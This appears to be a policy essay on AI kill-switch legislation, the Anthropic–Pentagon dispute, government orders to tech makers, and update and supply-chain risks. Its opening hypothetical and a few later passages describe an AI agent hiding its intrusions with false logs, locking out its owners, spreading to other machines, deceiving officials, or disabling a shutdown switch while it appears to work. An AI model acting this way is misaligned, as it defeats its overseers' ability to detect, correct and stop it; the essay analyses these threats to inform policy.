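The researchers consider a disaster small enough that people would still care about the law. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payment. It creates new passwords for itself and gives its owner false logs. The developer of the original model has no control over the adapted version or the machines it runs on.

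H.R. 9917 would do little in this case. The firm that runs the agent probably earns far less than $500 million from it and so falls outside the bill. The developer may be covered, but could only switch off its own service. The Secretary could learn of the incident late, because the false logs would hide it from the only people who could report it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. H.R. 9917 partly fills this gap by making large companies prepare a switch in advance and having CISA check that an order worked. However, it covers only the companies' own services, which were already the easiest to shut down.

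A power cut could still help against a moderately capable system on known machines. According to the study itself, though, it is unlikely to work if an agent can move to other computers faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. A capable system might also deceive or persuade the people who would give the order. The earlier steps can fail if the developer is unwilling to act, the developer has lost control, monitoring is compromised, or there is disagreement about whether the danger is real. An adversarial system would have reason to cause all four failures together.

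### Why open-weight copies escape

Every kill switch built into a model service depends on the service's operator. No single operator runs all the copies of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot change or recall copies that people have already downloaded. A shutdown instruction built into the weights would last only until someone with a copy removed it.

Lieu acknowledged in August that his bill would not affect open-weight models as written, and called them "a difficult problem". The text is slightly broader than that, because it would cover a cloud company that hosted a large open-weight model and earned $500 million from it, even if another company had trained the model. The Secretary could order that company to stop, but its customers could move to a smaller host or one in another country the same day.

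The largest open-weight models need servers that few people own, so a government could in principle reach most copies through data centres and network carriers, with the difficulties that the Brown study describes. A small model can run on a laptop without any connection. Nitzberg proposes his signal for data-centre chips, so it would not reach the laptop, and the police would have to find the machine itself.

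The chance to prevent this comes before a developer publishes a model's weights. California's recommendations would require independent testing during training as well as after release, and an auditor who found a dangerous ability during training could warn the state while the company still held the only copy. H.R. 9917 tells the Secretary, when updating the bill's definitions, to consider how developers make their weights available, so CISA could also raise the issue of publishing weights. But the bill doesn't let the department stop a developer from publishing them.

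## Orders to remove safeguards or open access

The kill-switch bills would require AI companies to keep a way to stop their models, whereas the Pentagon has wanted a model from Anthropic that the company can neither restrict nor withdraw. Because a maker controls its product, a regulator can get the maker to fix a fault, but a government can also get it to remove a protection.

### Two limits in a contract

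American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security work. The terms of use were looser than the public ones, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used the models and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

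In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency can buy location records from a data broker, and a model could combine millions of them into a file on each person.

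On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that the two threats conflict, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

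Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day, at 3:47 pm, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military. Within days, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had cut off access. The threat to use the Defense Production Act went no further, but negotiations continued. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

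### Who decides what is lawful

The government's case begins with accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts enforce them. An unelected supplier such as Anthropic that can forbid a lawful operation has a share of public power without answering to the public. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

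Michael also said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone them in real time for an exception to either limit. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, apparently the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took this as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

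Anthropic argued that the military decides how to fight, but a supplier decides what it will sell and knows best where its product fails. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), the company's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs.

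The accountability argument is a good reason not to let a vendor run a war, but it does not show that the vendor has to take part. Anthropic's power depended on the Pentagon's alternatives. For a time Anthropic was the only AI supplier approved for classified military work, so in January its two limits came fairly close to a veto. By September, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that about 90% of the classified work had moved elsewhere (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

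### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Michael's memo justifying the label warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Anthropic can do this to models on its own servers, as users of Fable 5 found in June. But the military's copies ran on systems that the Pentagon or its contractors controlled, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down those copies. To change Claude's behaviour there, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using.

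The D.C. Circuit, which heard Anthropic's other case, accepted a slower version of the worry, in which Anthropic changes Claude's behaviour by training new versions. The court said the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The concern is valid, because a military that wants current models has to accept new weights, and testing can miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations. But it applies to every AI supplier, and the government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

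A presidential memorandum issued on 5 June, NSPM-11, tells agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that a company could not withdraw a model even if it had safety concerns about its use. The wording also covers repairs, so a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would need permission to correct it. This makes sense during an operation, when a sudden change could itself be dangerous, but it could leave the fault in place for as long as the approval takes.

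### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had based the label on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, and they disagreed.

| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
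| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Was the label retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it followed from the refused contract term |
| Notice and a hearing | Anthropic should have had them first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Label set aside, along with the contractor boycott and the government-wide ban | Label stands |

The judges considered much the same events on the question of retaliation. Lin relied on Hegseth's post, in which he complained of "arrogance" and ideology, and on Michael's memo, in which he counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" towards its risk level. The same two limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and praised its work. In the Pentagon's favour, Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract, not just Anthropic's, include the "any lawful use" clause.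 Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it explains much less well why a contractor would be forbidden to use Claude in work that has nothing to do with the military.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law matters to other companies. The law describes a risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, for good reasons or bad. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant deceptive and hostile acts, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar criticism. If the majority is right, the government has little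 need for a power to order safeguards removed from products it buys, because the label can achieve the same result.

For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the wider boycott is void. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 20 November 2026).

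### Apple and the locked iPhone

After two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI had one attacker's work iPhone but not its passcode. The phone imposed longer waits after repeated wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten. On 16 February 2016, at the FBI's request, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software, for that phone only, that removed both protections. A computer could then try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes, because the phone took about 80 milliseconds to check each one.

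The FBI needed Apple because an iPhone runs only system software that carries Apple's signature. In a later filing, the Justice Department said it could demand Apple's source code and signing key instead. Apple estimated that the work the FBI wanted would take six to ten people two to four weeks, which is little for a company of its size. It was more concerned about later requests, and the Manhattan district attorney alone had 175 locked iPhones waiting.

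The government asked for a delay the day before the hearing and dropped the case a week later, because a third party had found a way into the phone. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had gone to court before exhausting its own options. A contractor known to another FBI unit had been close to a solution.

### Britain's secret notices

Apple's Advanced Data Protection encrypts a user's online backups with keys that Apple does not hold, so Apple cannot hand over the backups' contents. In January 2025 the British government issued Apple a secret order, called a technical capability notice, to make such backups accessible. These notices can require a company to remove encryption it has applied itself, and the company may not disclose the notice without permission. The public learned of Apple's notice from the *Washington Post*.

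Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February instead of building the access. This left backups there under its older system, where Apple holds the keys and can answer a warrant. Users elsewhere were unaffected. Apple also went to the tribunal that hears surveillance complaints, which in April refused to keep the existence of the case secret. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand, but by October newspapers were reporting a second notice, limited to British users.

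### India's compulsory app

In late November 2025 India's telecoms department gave phone makers 90 days to start installing Sanchar Saathi, a government app, on new phones. Makers were also to try to add it through a software update to phones already made and in the shops. Such an update normally goes to every phone of the same model, so it could have reached people who had already bought theirs. The app helps users block stolen phones and report fraud, and had a good record of recovering lost phones. But the order also required makers to ensure that nobody could disable or restrict its functions, and the app could ask for access to calls and messages.

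Opposition politicians and privacy groups objected as soon as the order became public, and Apple reportedly planned to refuse. A minister said that users could delete the app, which was hard to reconcile with the order's text. The government withdrew the order on 3 December, a few days after issuing it, saying that enough people were installing the app voluntarily. Indian users avoided the requirement because the order became public, which the British notices are designed to prevent.

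### What the law lets a government demand

| Tool | Who can use it | What it can require | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Writs Act (US, 1789) | A federal judge | Help in carrying out a warrant or another court order | The help must be necessary and the burden reasonable |
| Defense Production Act (US, 1950) | The president, usually through a department | Accepting defence orders and filling them first | A company may reject an order for something it does not supply |
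| Technical capability notice (UK, 2016) | The home secretary, with a judicial commissioner's approval | Keeping the ability to give access, including by removing the company's own encryption | Necessity and proportionality; the company can ask for a review |
| Telecom cyber security rules (India, 2024) | The central government | Steps by makers of phones and other equipment | Challenge in the courts |

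The All Writs Act lets courts issue orders that help them exercise powers they already have. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order under the Act requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court reasoned that the company was closely connected to the matter, the help took little work, and the FBI had no other way to record the numbers. Ordering a company to write new software that defeats its own security demands more of it. In a Brooklyn drug case in February 2016, a magistrate judge refused to make Apple unlock a phone, reasoning that Congress had considered giving the government such a power and had not done so.

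Under the Defense Production Act, Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply a Claude without the two limits. It could also have relied on a rule that lets a company reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. The government would have answered that it wanted the model Anthropic was already supplying, and that private terms cannot prevail over a law meant to override them. No court appears to have decided whether the act can strip usage limits from software. The government's answer looks fairly strong if the limits exist only in a contract, but it would be weaker if Claude were trained to refuse a task, because Anthropic would then have to make a different model.

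Apple also argued in 2016 that the order would compel its speech by making it write code that expressed a view about security it rejected. American appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to express ideas, but they give less protection to what the code does when it runs. The government replied that a phone would process Apple's code and no person would read it. The case ended before any judge ruled on the point.

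Most courts would not accept that every order to write code violates the First Amendment, because a regulator then could not make a carmaker correct software that drives past school buses. Apple's claim about its signature is narrower and stronger, because by signing software Apple vouches for it to every phone that checks the signature. A chatbot developer has a stronger claim still, since a chatbot's output is language, and an order about what it will say resembles an order to a publisher. However, Justice Amy Coney Barrett has questioned whether the First Amendment protects a platform's moderation choices when a company leaves them to AI. Neither Anthropic ruling settled the question, because the First Amendment dispute was over whether the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements.

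### Selling, fixing and building

If a company refuses to sell, the state can look for another supplier. Lin did not object to the Pentagon doing so, and Anthropic accepted that it could. The government turned to compulsion when it threatened to force the sale and then set out to punish the refusal with measures that reached far beyond its own contracts.

An order to fix a fault is more demanding, but the company already owes its customers that fix. The order addresses an identifiable fault, such as a car moving off while children are crossing, and most owners would want the update.

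The FBI and the British government wanted Apple to make software it had chosen not to make and to use it against people who relied on its protection. Most iPhone owners would have refused that software. Such demands also harm people who are not suspects, because those who think an update may have been made for the police have a reason to stop installing updates, including the ones that close security holes.

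India's order was somewhere between a fix and a tool against users. Phone fraud is a real problem, but the order required phones that had no fault to carry government software that their owners could not restrict. Letting owners delete the app would have removed most of the objection.

The Pentagon's demand is harder to classify, because the Pentagon was the user and dropping two contract clauses required no new code. The people with the most to lose, Americans whose records an agency might search and anyone a weapon might select as a target, had no say in the contract. Apart from the threats, it was a fairly ordinary purchasing dispute. An order to retrain Claude to carry out mass surveillance would have been much closer to what the FBI wanted from Apple, even though the customer wanted the change.

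### An order to leave a flaw alone

A government might order a phone maker to leave a flaw unfixed for six months because police can use it to read a suspect's messages. The maker would write no code, so the compelled-speech argument would barely apply, and it would build nothing new. But everyone else with that phone model would remain exposed to any criminal who found the same flaw. The order therefore belongs in the same category as the FBI's demand to Apple, and a rule that covered only orders to write code would leave it out.

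British law already comes close to this. Since 2024, the home secretary has been able to require a company to give advance warning of certain changes. A company that asks for a review of a notice may not make changes that would reduce the state's existing access until the review is over.

A narrower version is easier to defend. A judge could let the maker withhold the fix from only the suspect's phone for a few weeks. Staged rollouts already leave some devices without a fix for days, so the maker might need little new software. But the suspect's phone would have to keep reporting that it was up to date, and a maker that did this to one customer could no longer promise the others that their own phones' reports were true.

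## Faulty updates, attacks and foreign control

A faulty update can break a whole fleet in minutes, through the same channel that can repair it in days. Worn parts and careless drivers cause mostly unrelated failures, which come a few at a time, but copies of one program all contain the same mistake. Suppose each of 100,000 vehicles has a separate 2% chance of a fault. About 2,000 will have it, almost always between 1,850 and 2,150, and garages can cope with that many breakdowns. If instead a single update goes to all 100,000 vehicles and has a 2% chance of containing the fault, the average is still 2,000. But the actual number is either zero or 100,000, and garages cannot cope with 100,000 breakdowns on one morning.

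### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that watches business computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a small file that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's count. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts this at less than 1% of all Windows devices. But the machines belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

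CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a version of Falcon released that February, which introduced a new kind of detection rule. The rule listed 21 pieces of information to check, but the code that fed it supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because the test rules and the first rules CrowdStrike sent to customers accepted any value for the 21st item. A rule in the July file required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read an item that did not exist. Because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole machine.

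Restarting usually didn't help, because Falcon loaded early and read the same file again. CrowdStrike could not repair the computers with another remote update, so technicians had to repair each one by hand in person. About 99% of Falcon installations were back online by 29 July.

As was its practice, CrowdStrike had not sent the file out in stages, because such files are meant to counter new attack techniques quickly. It now sends them to a test group first, then to successively larger groups, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

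Outside approval would probably not have caught the fault either. CrowdStrike puts each version of Falcon through Microsoft's certification tests, but those tests use the rule files current at the time. The company classes later files as configuration data, not code, so it releases them between certifications. A regulator that approves driving software in advance, as China's does, would have to decide whether to treat a map edit or a weather setting as software too.

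Machines running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. An organisation with a mix of systems therefore lost only some of them.

### Sending an update in stages

Take the same 100,000 vehicles and the same 2% chance of a dangerous fault, but send the update to 1,000 of them first. Suppose this trial has a 90% chance of revealing the fault if there is one. The first 1,000 vehicles are exposed either way, and the other 99,000 only if the trial misses it. The average number exposed is

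*0.02 × (1,000 + 0.1 × 99,000) = 218*

instead of 2,000. The chance that the whole fleet gets the fault falls from one in 50 to one in 500.

A 90% chance of detection is realistic for a fault like CrowdStrike's, which a test group would have revealed almost at once, but optimistic for rare faults. If a fault appears in a given vehicle with probability *q* per day, the chance that 1,000 vehicles reveal it within *T* days is about 1 − e<sup>−1,000*qT*</sup>. Reaching 90% takes 2.3 days for a fault that appears in one vehicle in 1,000 each day, and 230 days for one that appears in one in 100,000. Waymo's school-bus fault was probably closer to the second kind, since the first known incident came a month after the release. Makers cannot hold back every update for that long, so they have to look for rare faults in simulation.

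### When to skip the stages

Waiting has a cost if the old behaviour is itself dangerous. Let *h* be the average harm that the old fault does per vehicle per day, and *T* the number of days that the trial lasts. Let *H* be the harm per vehicle that a new fault would do before the maker withdrew the update, *p* the chance that the update contains such a fault, and *c* the chance that the trial catches it. For each vehicle outside the trial, staging costs about *hT* and saves *pcH*, so the maker should skip the trial if

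*hT > pcH*

In the example, *pc* is 0.018, so a two-day trial is worthwhile only if the new fault would do at least 111 times as much harm per vehicle as the old one does in a day. This is a strong case for rushing when the old fault is injuring people every day. But a hurried fix is more likely to contain a mistake, and if *p* rises to 20%, the factor falls to about 11. Many old faults are also dangerous only in rare situations, whereas a new fault in the brakes would threaten every trip.

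A maker can often avoid choosing between an immediate and a staged repair by restricting the product first, as Waymo did after one of its cars drove into a flood. The restriction removes most of the danger, so *h* is close to zero and a slow rollout does little harm. A government that needs to act quickly should therefore usually order an immediate restriction and leave the maker time to stage the repair. It should order the whole repair at once if people are being hurt now, no simple restriction would protect them, and the maker can quickly restore the old version if the new one is worse. The last condition matters because a maker may be unable to repair crashed machines remotely, as CrowdStrike was.

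### When a system that people rely on stops

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on American hospitals. They were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses for signs of ransomware, which gave them a baseline. On 19 July they detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. They judged that 239 of the 1,098 services that had stopped responding dealt directly with patients, such as those providing access to medical records, scans and fetal monitors. About 58% of the detected outages ended within six hours, and about 8% lasted more than two days.

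On a normal day, the connections that let other software read patient records failed about six times. That day they failed 128 times, which chance cannot explain. The researchers could see that a service had stopped responding, but not whether staff had found a way round the problem, and they did not count patients harmed.

Longer outages do more damage. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of case studies and social media posts, describes an attack on a hospital in Dax, France, where staff cancelled operations because they could no longer trace which instruments were sterile. Elsewhere, staff lost track of patients when bed monitoring failed, and broken paging and door systems got in the way of urgent care. Hospitals forced onto backup procedures by an attack stay on them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience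 in the Face of Disruption*. A government order can cut off access for almost as long. One left users without Fable 5 for 18 days.

The June shutdown was milder in one respect, because customers' own computers kept working and they could switch to older Claude models or a competitor. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises firms to plan for the next one. A second supplier helps only if its product runs on a different underlying model and the order does not cover every large model. A firm that has handed a task entirely to AI agents may also have nobody left who knows how to do it. Hospitals can fall back on paper procedures, though Tully and colleagues note that staff are often poorly prepared to use them and make more errors when they do.

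### Does a shutdown switch invite attack?

Anyone who gains control of a kill switch can cause such an outage deliberately. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls the switches in the US bill backdoors that attackers would inevitably target. It argues that as AI agents spread into banking, power and water, the bill would build a point of failure into all of them.

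The National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while leaving the government a way to listen. The chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field with each call. Officials could use it to recover the key to the conversation, and two federal agencies were each to hold half of the information needed to do this. In 1994 researchers found a serious flaw.

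The flaw let the people the backdoor was meant to catch keep the government out, although CyberScoop describes it as letting outsiders exploit the backdoor. Matt Blaze, then at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the access field in about 65,000 tries, because the receiving chip checked it with a code of only 16 bits. The user could then use the government's own encryption without giving the government access. The equivalent for a kill switch would be an operator, or an AI system, disabling the switch while it still appeared to work.

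The article acknowledges that the comparison is limited because Clipper threatened the secrecy of calls, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. A stolen listening key might go unnoticed for years, whereas a shutdown is obvious and the company can usually reverse it. Still, a few hours offline could be enough for an attacker who struck during an emergency.

A stronger reply is that makers already have these controls. Anthropic turned off two models in an evening without any kill-switch law, and a thief with the right access to its systems could presumably have done the same. Requiring a company to maintain that ability adds little that a thief could exploit. This reply holds for H.R. 9917 as written, because the Secretary of Homeland Security would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out. The reply would fail if officials had their own connection to the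 system, because a thief could then attack the government instead of the company. Frazier (2026) complains in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it unclear who would use a switch, what it would stop and when.

Several design choices determine how attractive a switch is to an attacker:

| Choice | Harder to abuse | Easier to abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops the system | The company's staff, on a written order | An official's computer, directly |
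| How staff check the order | A signature, or a call back to a known number | They accept any plausible message |
| How many people must agree | Two or more | One, with a single password |
| What one command can stop | One model, account or region | Everything |
| What happens if the signal fails | The system keeps running | The system stops |

California's law on geofencing messages to driverless cars does not require a code or signature, which could leave the messages open to forgery. Anyone who jammed Nitzberg's proposed signal for data-centre chips could stop the chips. Safer options are usually slower, however. Two people take longer to agree than one, and a system that keeps running without a signal is also harder to stop if it is out of control. Most incidents so far have allowed time for a phone call, which favours the safer options for now.

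### Chinese and Russian software in American cars

A government with legal power over a manufacturer doesn't need to steal its keys to control its products. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made this argument about cars in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). China and Russia can compel their companies, including carmakers and suppliers, to cooperate with the security services. The bureau argued that the two governments could use those companies to collect data from American cars or control them remotely.

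Its rule covers software that connects a car to outside networks and software that can do all of the driving. Since 17 March 2026, the rule has barred carmakers from using new software of either kind from companies under Chinese or Russian control in cars for the American market, unless Commerce authorises it. Cars from before model year 2027 are exempt, and a similar ban on connection hardware starts with model year 2030. Chinese-controlled carmakers may not sell cars with such systems, even if the software comes from elsewhere.

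The bureau's treatment of older code shows that it worries mainly about the update channel. The rule, *ICTS Supply Chain* (eCFR, 2025), allows software components written before 17 March to stay in new cars if no Chinese- or Russian-controlled company maintains or alters them afterwards. This stops Beijing from using updates to change a car later, but it also prevents the people who know the code best from fixing it, so others must fix any faults they left.

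Carmakers must certify where their software comes from at least 60 days before the first sale or import of each model year, according to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026). An ordinary update does not require a new certificate, so the government relies on carmakers to check their own updates. Ford has asked for permission to keep importing its Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China (AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026)). Commerce does not publish its decisions on such requests, so buyers cannot learn which Chinese software it considered safe, or why.

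Congress may go further and ban Chinese cars for at least 15 years. Stumpf reports in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that the House will vote on the bill in the week of 7 December, under an expedited procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. One of its sponsors, John Moolenaar, calls the cars "rolling data collection devices" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). The sponsors talk at least as much about subsidies and jobs, so it is hard to tell how much of the bill a security risk alone would justify. A 15-year ban fits the trade argument better, because a security problem in an update channel might have a technical solution.

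### The Oslo bus tests

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, tested two electric buses for cyber risks in 2025, a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. It took them into a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025) reports that Yutong could reach each of its buses over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and run diagnostics. The connection gave access to the battery and power-supply controls, so in theory Yutong could stop a bus or make it unusable. The cameras were not online and could not send pictures to anyone.

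The testers inferred from Yutong's access that it could stop a bus, but did not report stopping one remotely. ScandAsia adds that they found no evidence of misuse. Yutong replied that it updates buses only with the operator's approval, and that updates do not affect vehicle control (Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). Both accounts could be accurate if the approval requirement is company policy. Such a policy would do little to reassure Ruter, because the fear is that the Chinese government would order Yutong to break it.

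The comparison between the two buses is weak evidence about China. The Dutch bus was safer from remote interference because it could not receive remote updates, and a new European bus with a mobile connection might carry much the same risk from its own maker. The American rule would not have covered either bus, because it excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds.

Ruter kept its buses and set out to control their connection to the outside. The Yutong bus has only one such connection, so it is easy to cut off, and Ruter can delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reach the bus. It is also tightening its purchasing rules. Ruter compared its current buses to a car from 2016. Controlling the connection will get harder as buses gain driver assistance, because more of their systems will depend on one another and on the connection.

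### Feared abroad, wanted at home

A standard that China published on 2 July 2026 requires new car models with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management from January 2027. *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026) reports this alongside Washington's efforts to keep connected Chinese cars out of the US. Both governments want similar capabilities in cars at home, and each has reason to fear those capabilities in cars from the other country.

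This is consistent if what matters is who gives the orders. Americans can sue or vote out an administration that misuses its powers over carmakers, but they cannot do either to the Chinese government. A country can therefore reasonably allow its own officials a power that it would refuse a foreign state. The argument is weaker for Chinese drivers, who have few ways to resist their own government's use of the channel.

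The same risk applies to American products abroad. In June the Commerce Department used its power over an American company to cut off foreign users, including those in friendly countries. Apart from the secrecy, this fairly closely matches the bureau's description of how China could use its carmakers. CyberScoop questions whether any foreign government would run American AI agents if their makers had to keep a remote shutdown ready, and reports that Europe is already developing alternatives to American technology. A kill-switch law would add little to the practical risk, since the June order didn't need one, but it would make the risk harder for foreign buyers to ignore.

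Ruter's solution of delaying or inspecting updates does not work for a hosted model, because the customer never receives them. A foreign government could ask for copies that run on machines the developer cannot reach, as the Pentagon had. The government would then have to install every safety fix itself, and the developer might need a US export licence to hand over the weights.

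## Do these powers serve safety or concentrate power?

Few people want a foreign government to be able to change how the cars on their streets behave, but whether their own government should have that power is a harder question. Supporters say such powers protect the public, and critics say they give too few people too much control. Both arguments rest on premises that hold better for some kinds of order than for others.

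### The argument from safety

1. Some harms appear only after people have started using a system.
2. Makers left to themselves correct these harms too little or too late.
3. Officials can identify the fault.
4. A change to the whole fleet fixes it.
5. If the change turns out to be wrong, the maker can undo it.

If all five hold, officials should be able to order changes to fleets already in use.

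Some harms appear only after deployment, as Waymo's school-bus fault did, which helps to justify corrective orders and stop orders. Lawmakers who require a speed limiter are acting on a harm that is already well known, so they need a different argument. To justify ordering a safeguard's removal, a government has to claim that the safeguard is itself the fault. The Pentagon came close to this when it treated Anthropic as a danger to military operations.

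AI makers have a mixed record of acting in time. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days without being ordered to, but its own users could see the problem. Makers have less reason to hurry when the harm falls on people who are not their customers, or when a fix would annoy their customers. X's paying users were the people making fake nudes with Grok, and the women in the pictures may not have had accounts. The case for government orders is therefore strongest where a product endangers people who do not use it.

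Officials can order a company to correct a fault without identifying it, which they often cannot do. They can show that self-driving cars keep hitting things and leave the engineers to find out why. They need to know much more if they specify the change themselves, or if they order a shutdown because of a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. In June the Commerce Department published no assessment of the flaw it feared in Fable 5.

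Calling something a "fault" also assumes an agreed standard. According to Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, China's internet regulator reportedly makes AI companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Officials there can define a fault precisely, but what they count as a fault may be an honest answer. Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods for making a model refuse to give bomb recipes work equally well for making it refuse questions about history. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor contest it. Under that test, much political censorship would be misuse and recalls would not, although governments would argue about the cases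 in between.

A fleet-wide change works well when every unit has the same faulty software. It does nothing about downloaded copies of an open-weight model, or about human mistakes such as the one that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin. It may also fail in the emergencies that people fear most. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers. In that case, the company could not carry out an order to change the AI.

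A maker can undo a change to software more often than it can undo the effects. Anthropic restored Fable 5, but its customers had still lost 18 days of access. Reversibility does have an advantage, though. As the law professor Jonathan Zittrain pointed out in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), a court has less reason to ban a product before the evidence is in if it can have the product recalled later. Similarly, a regulator could let a new driving system onto the road sooner if it knew that it could restrict the cars within a day.

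Governments may also fail to undo their own powers. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) mathematically models governments that adopt AI for administrative decisions under pressure to save money or time. When the pressure passes, a well-meaning government dismantles part of what it built, but stops when the next step no longer seems worthwhile, which can be while the system is still easy to abuse. The model covers AI that officials use themselves, but something similar happened after June, when Anthropic's promises to the government outlasted the controls on Fable 5.

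### TiVo and perfect enforcement

Zittrain wrote about "tethered appliances", devices that their makers can change remotely after sale and that nobody else can easily change. He expected regulators to use this connection to have limits built in before sale, order changes to devices already in people's homes, and collect information about the devices' owners. His main example of a change ordered after sale did not concern safety.

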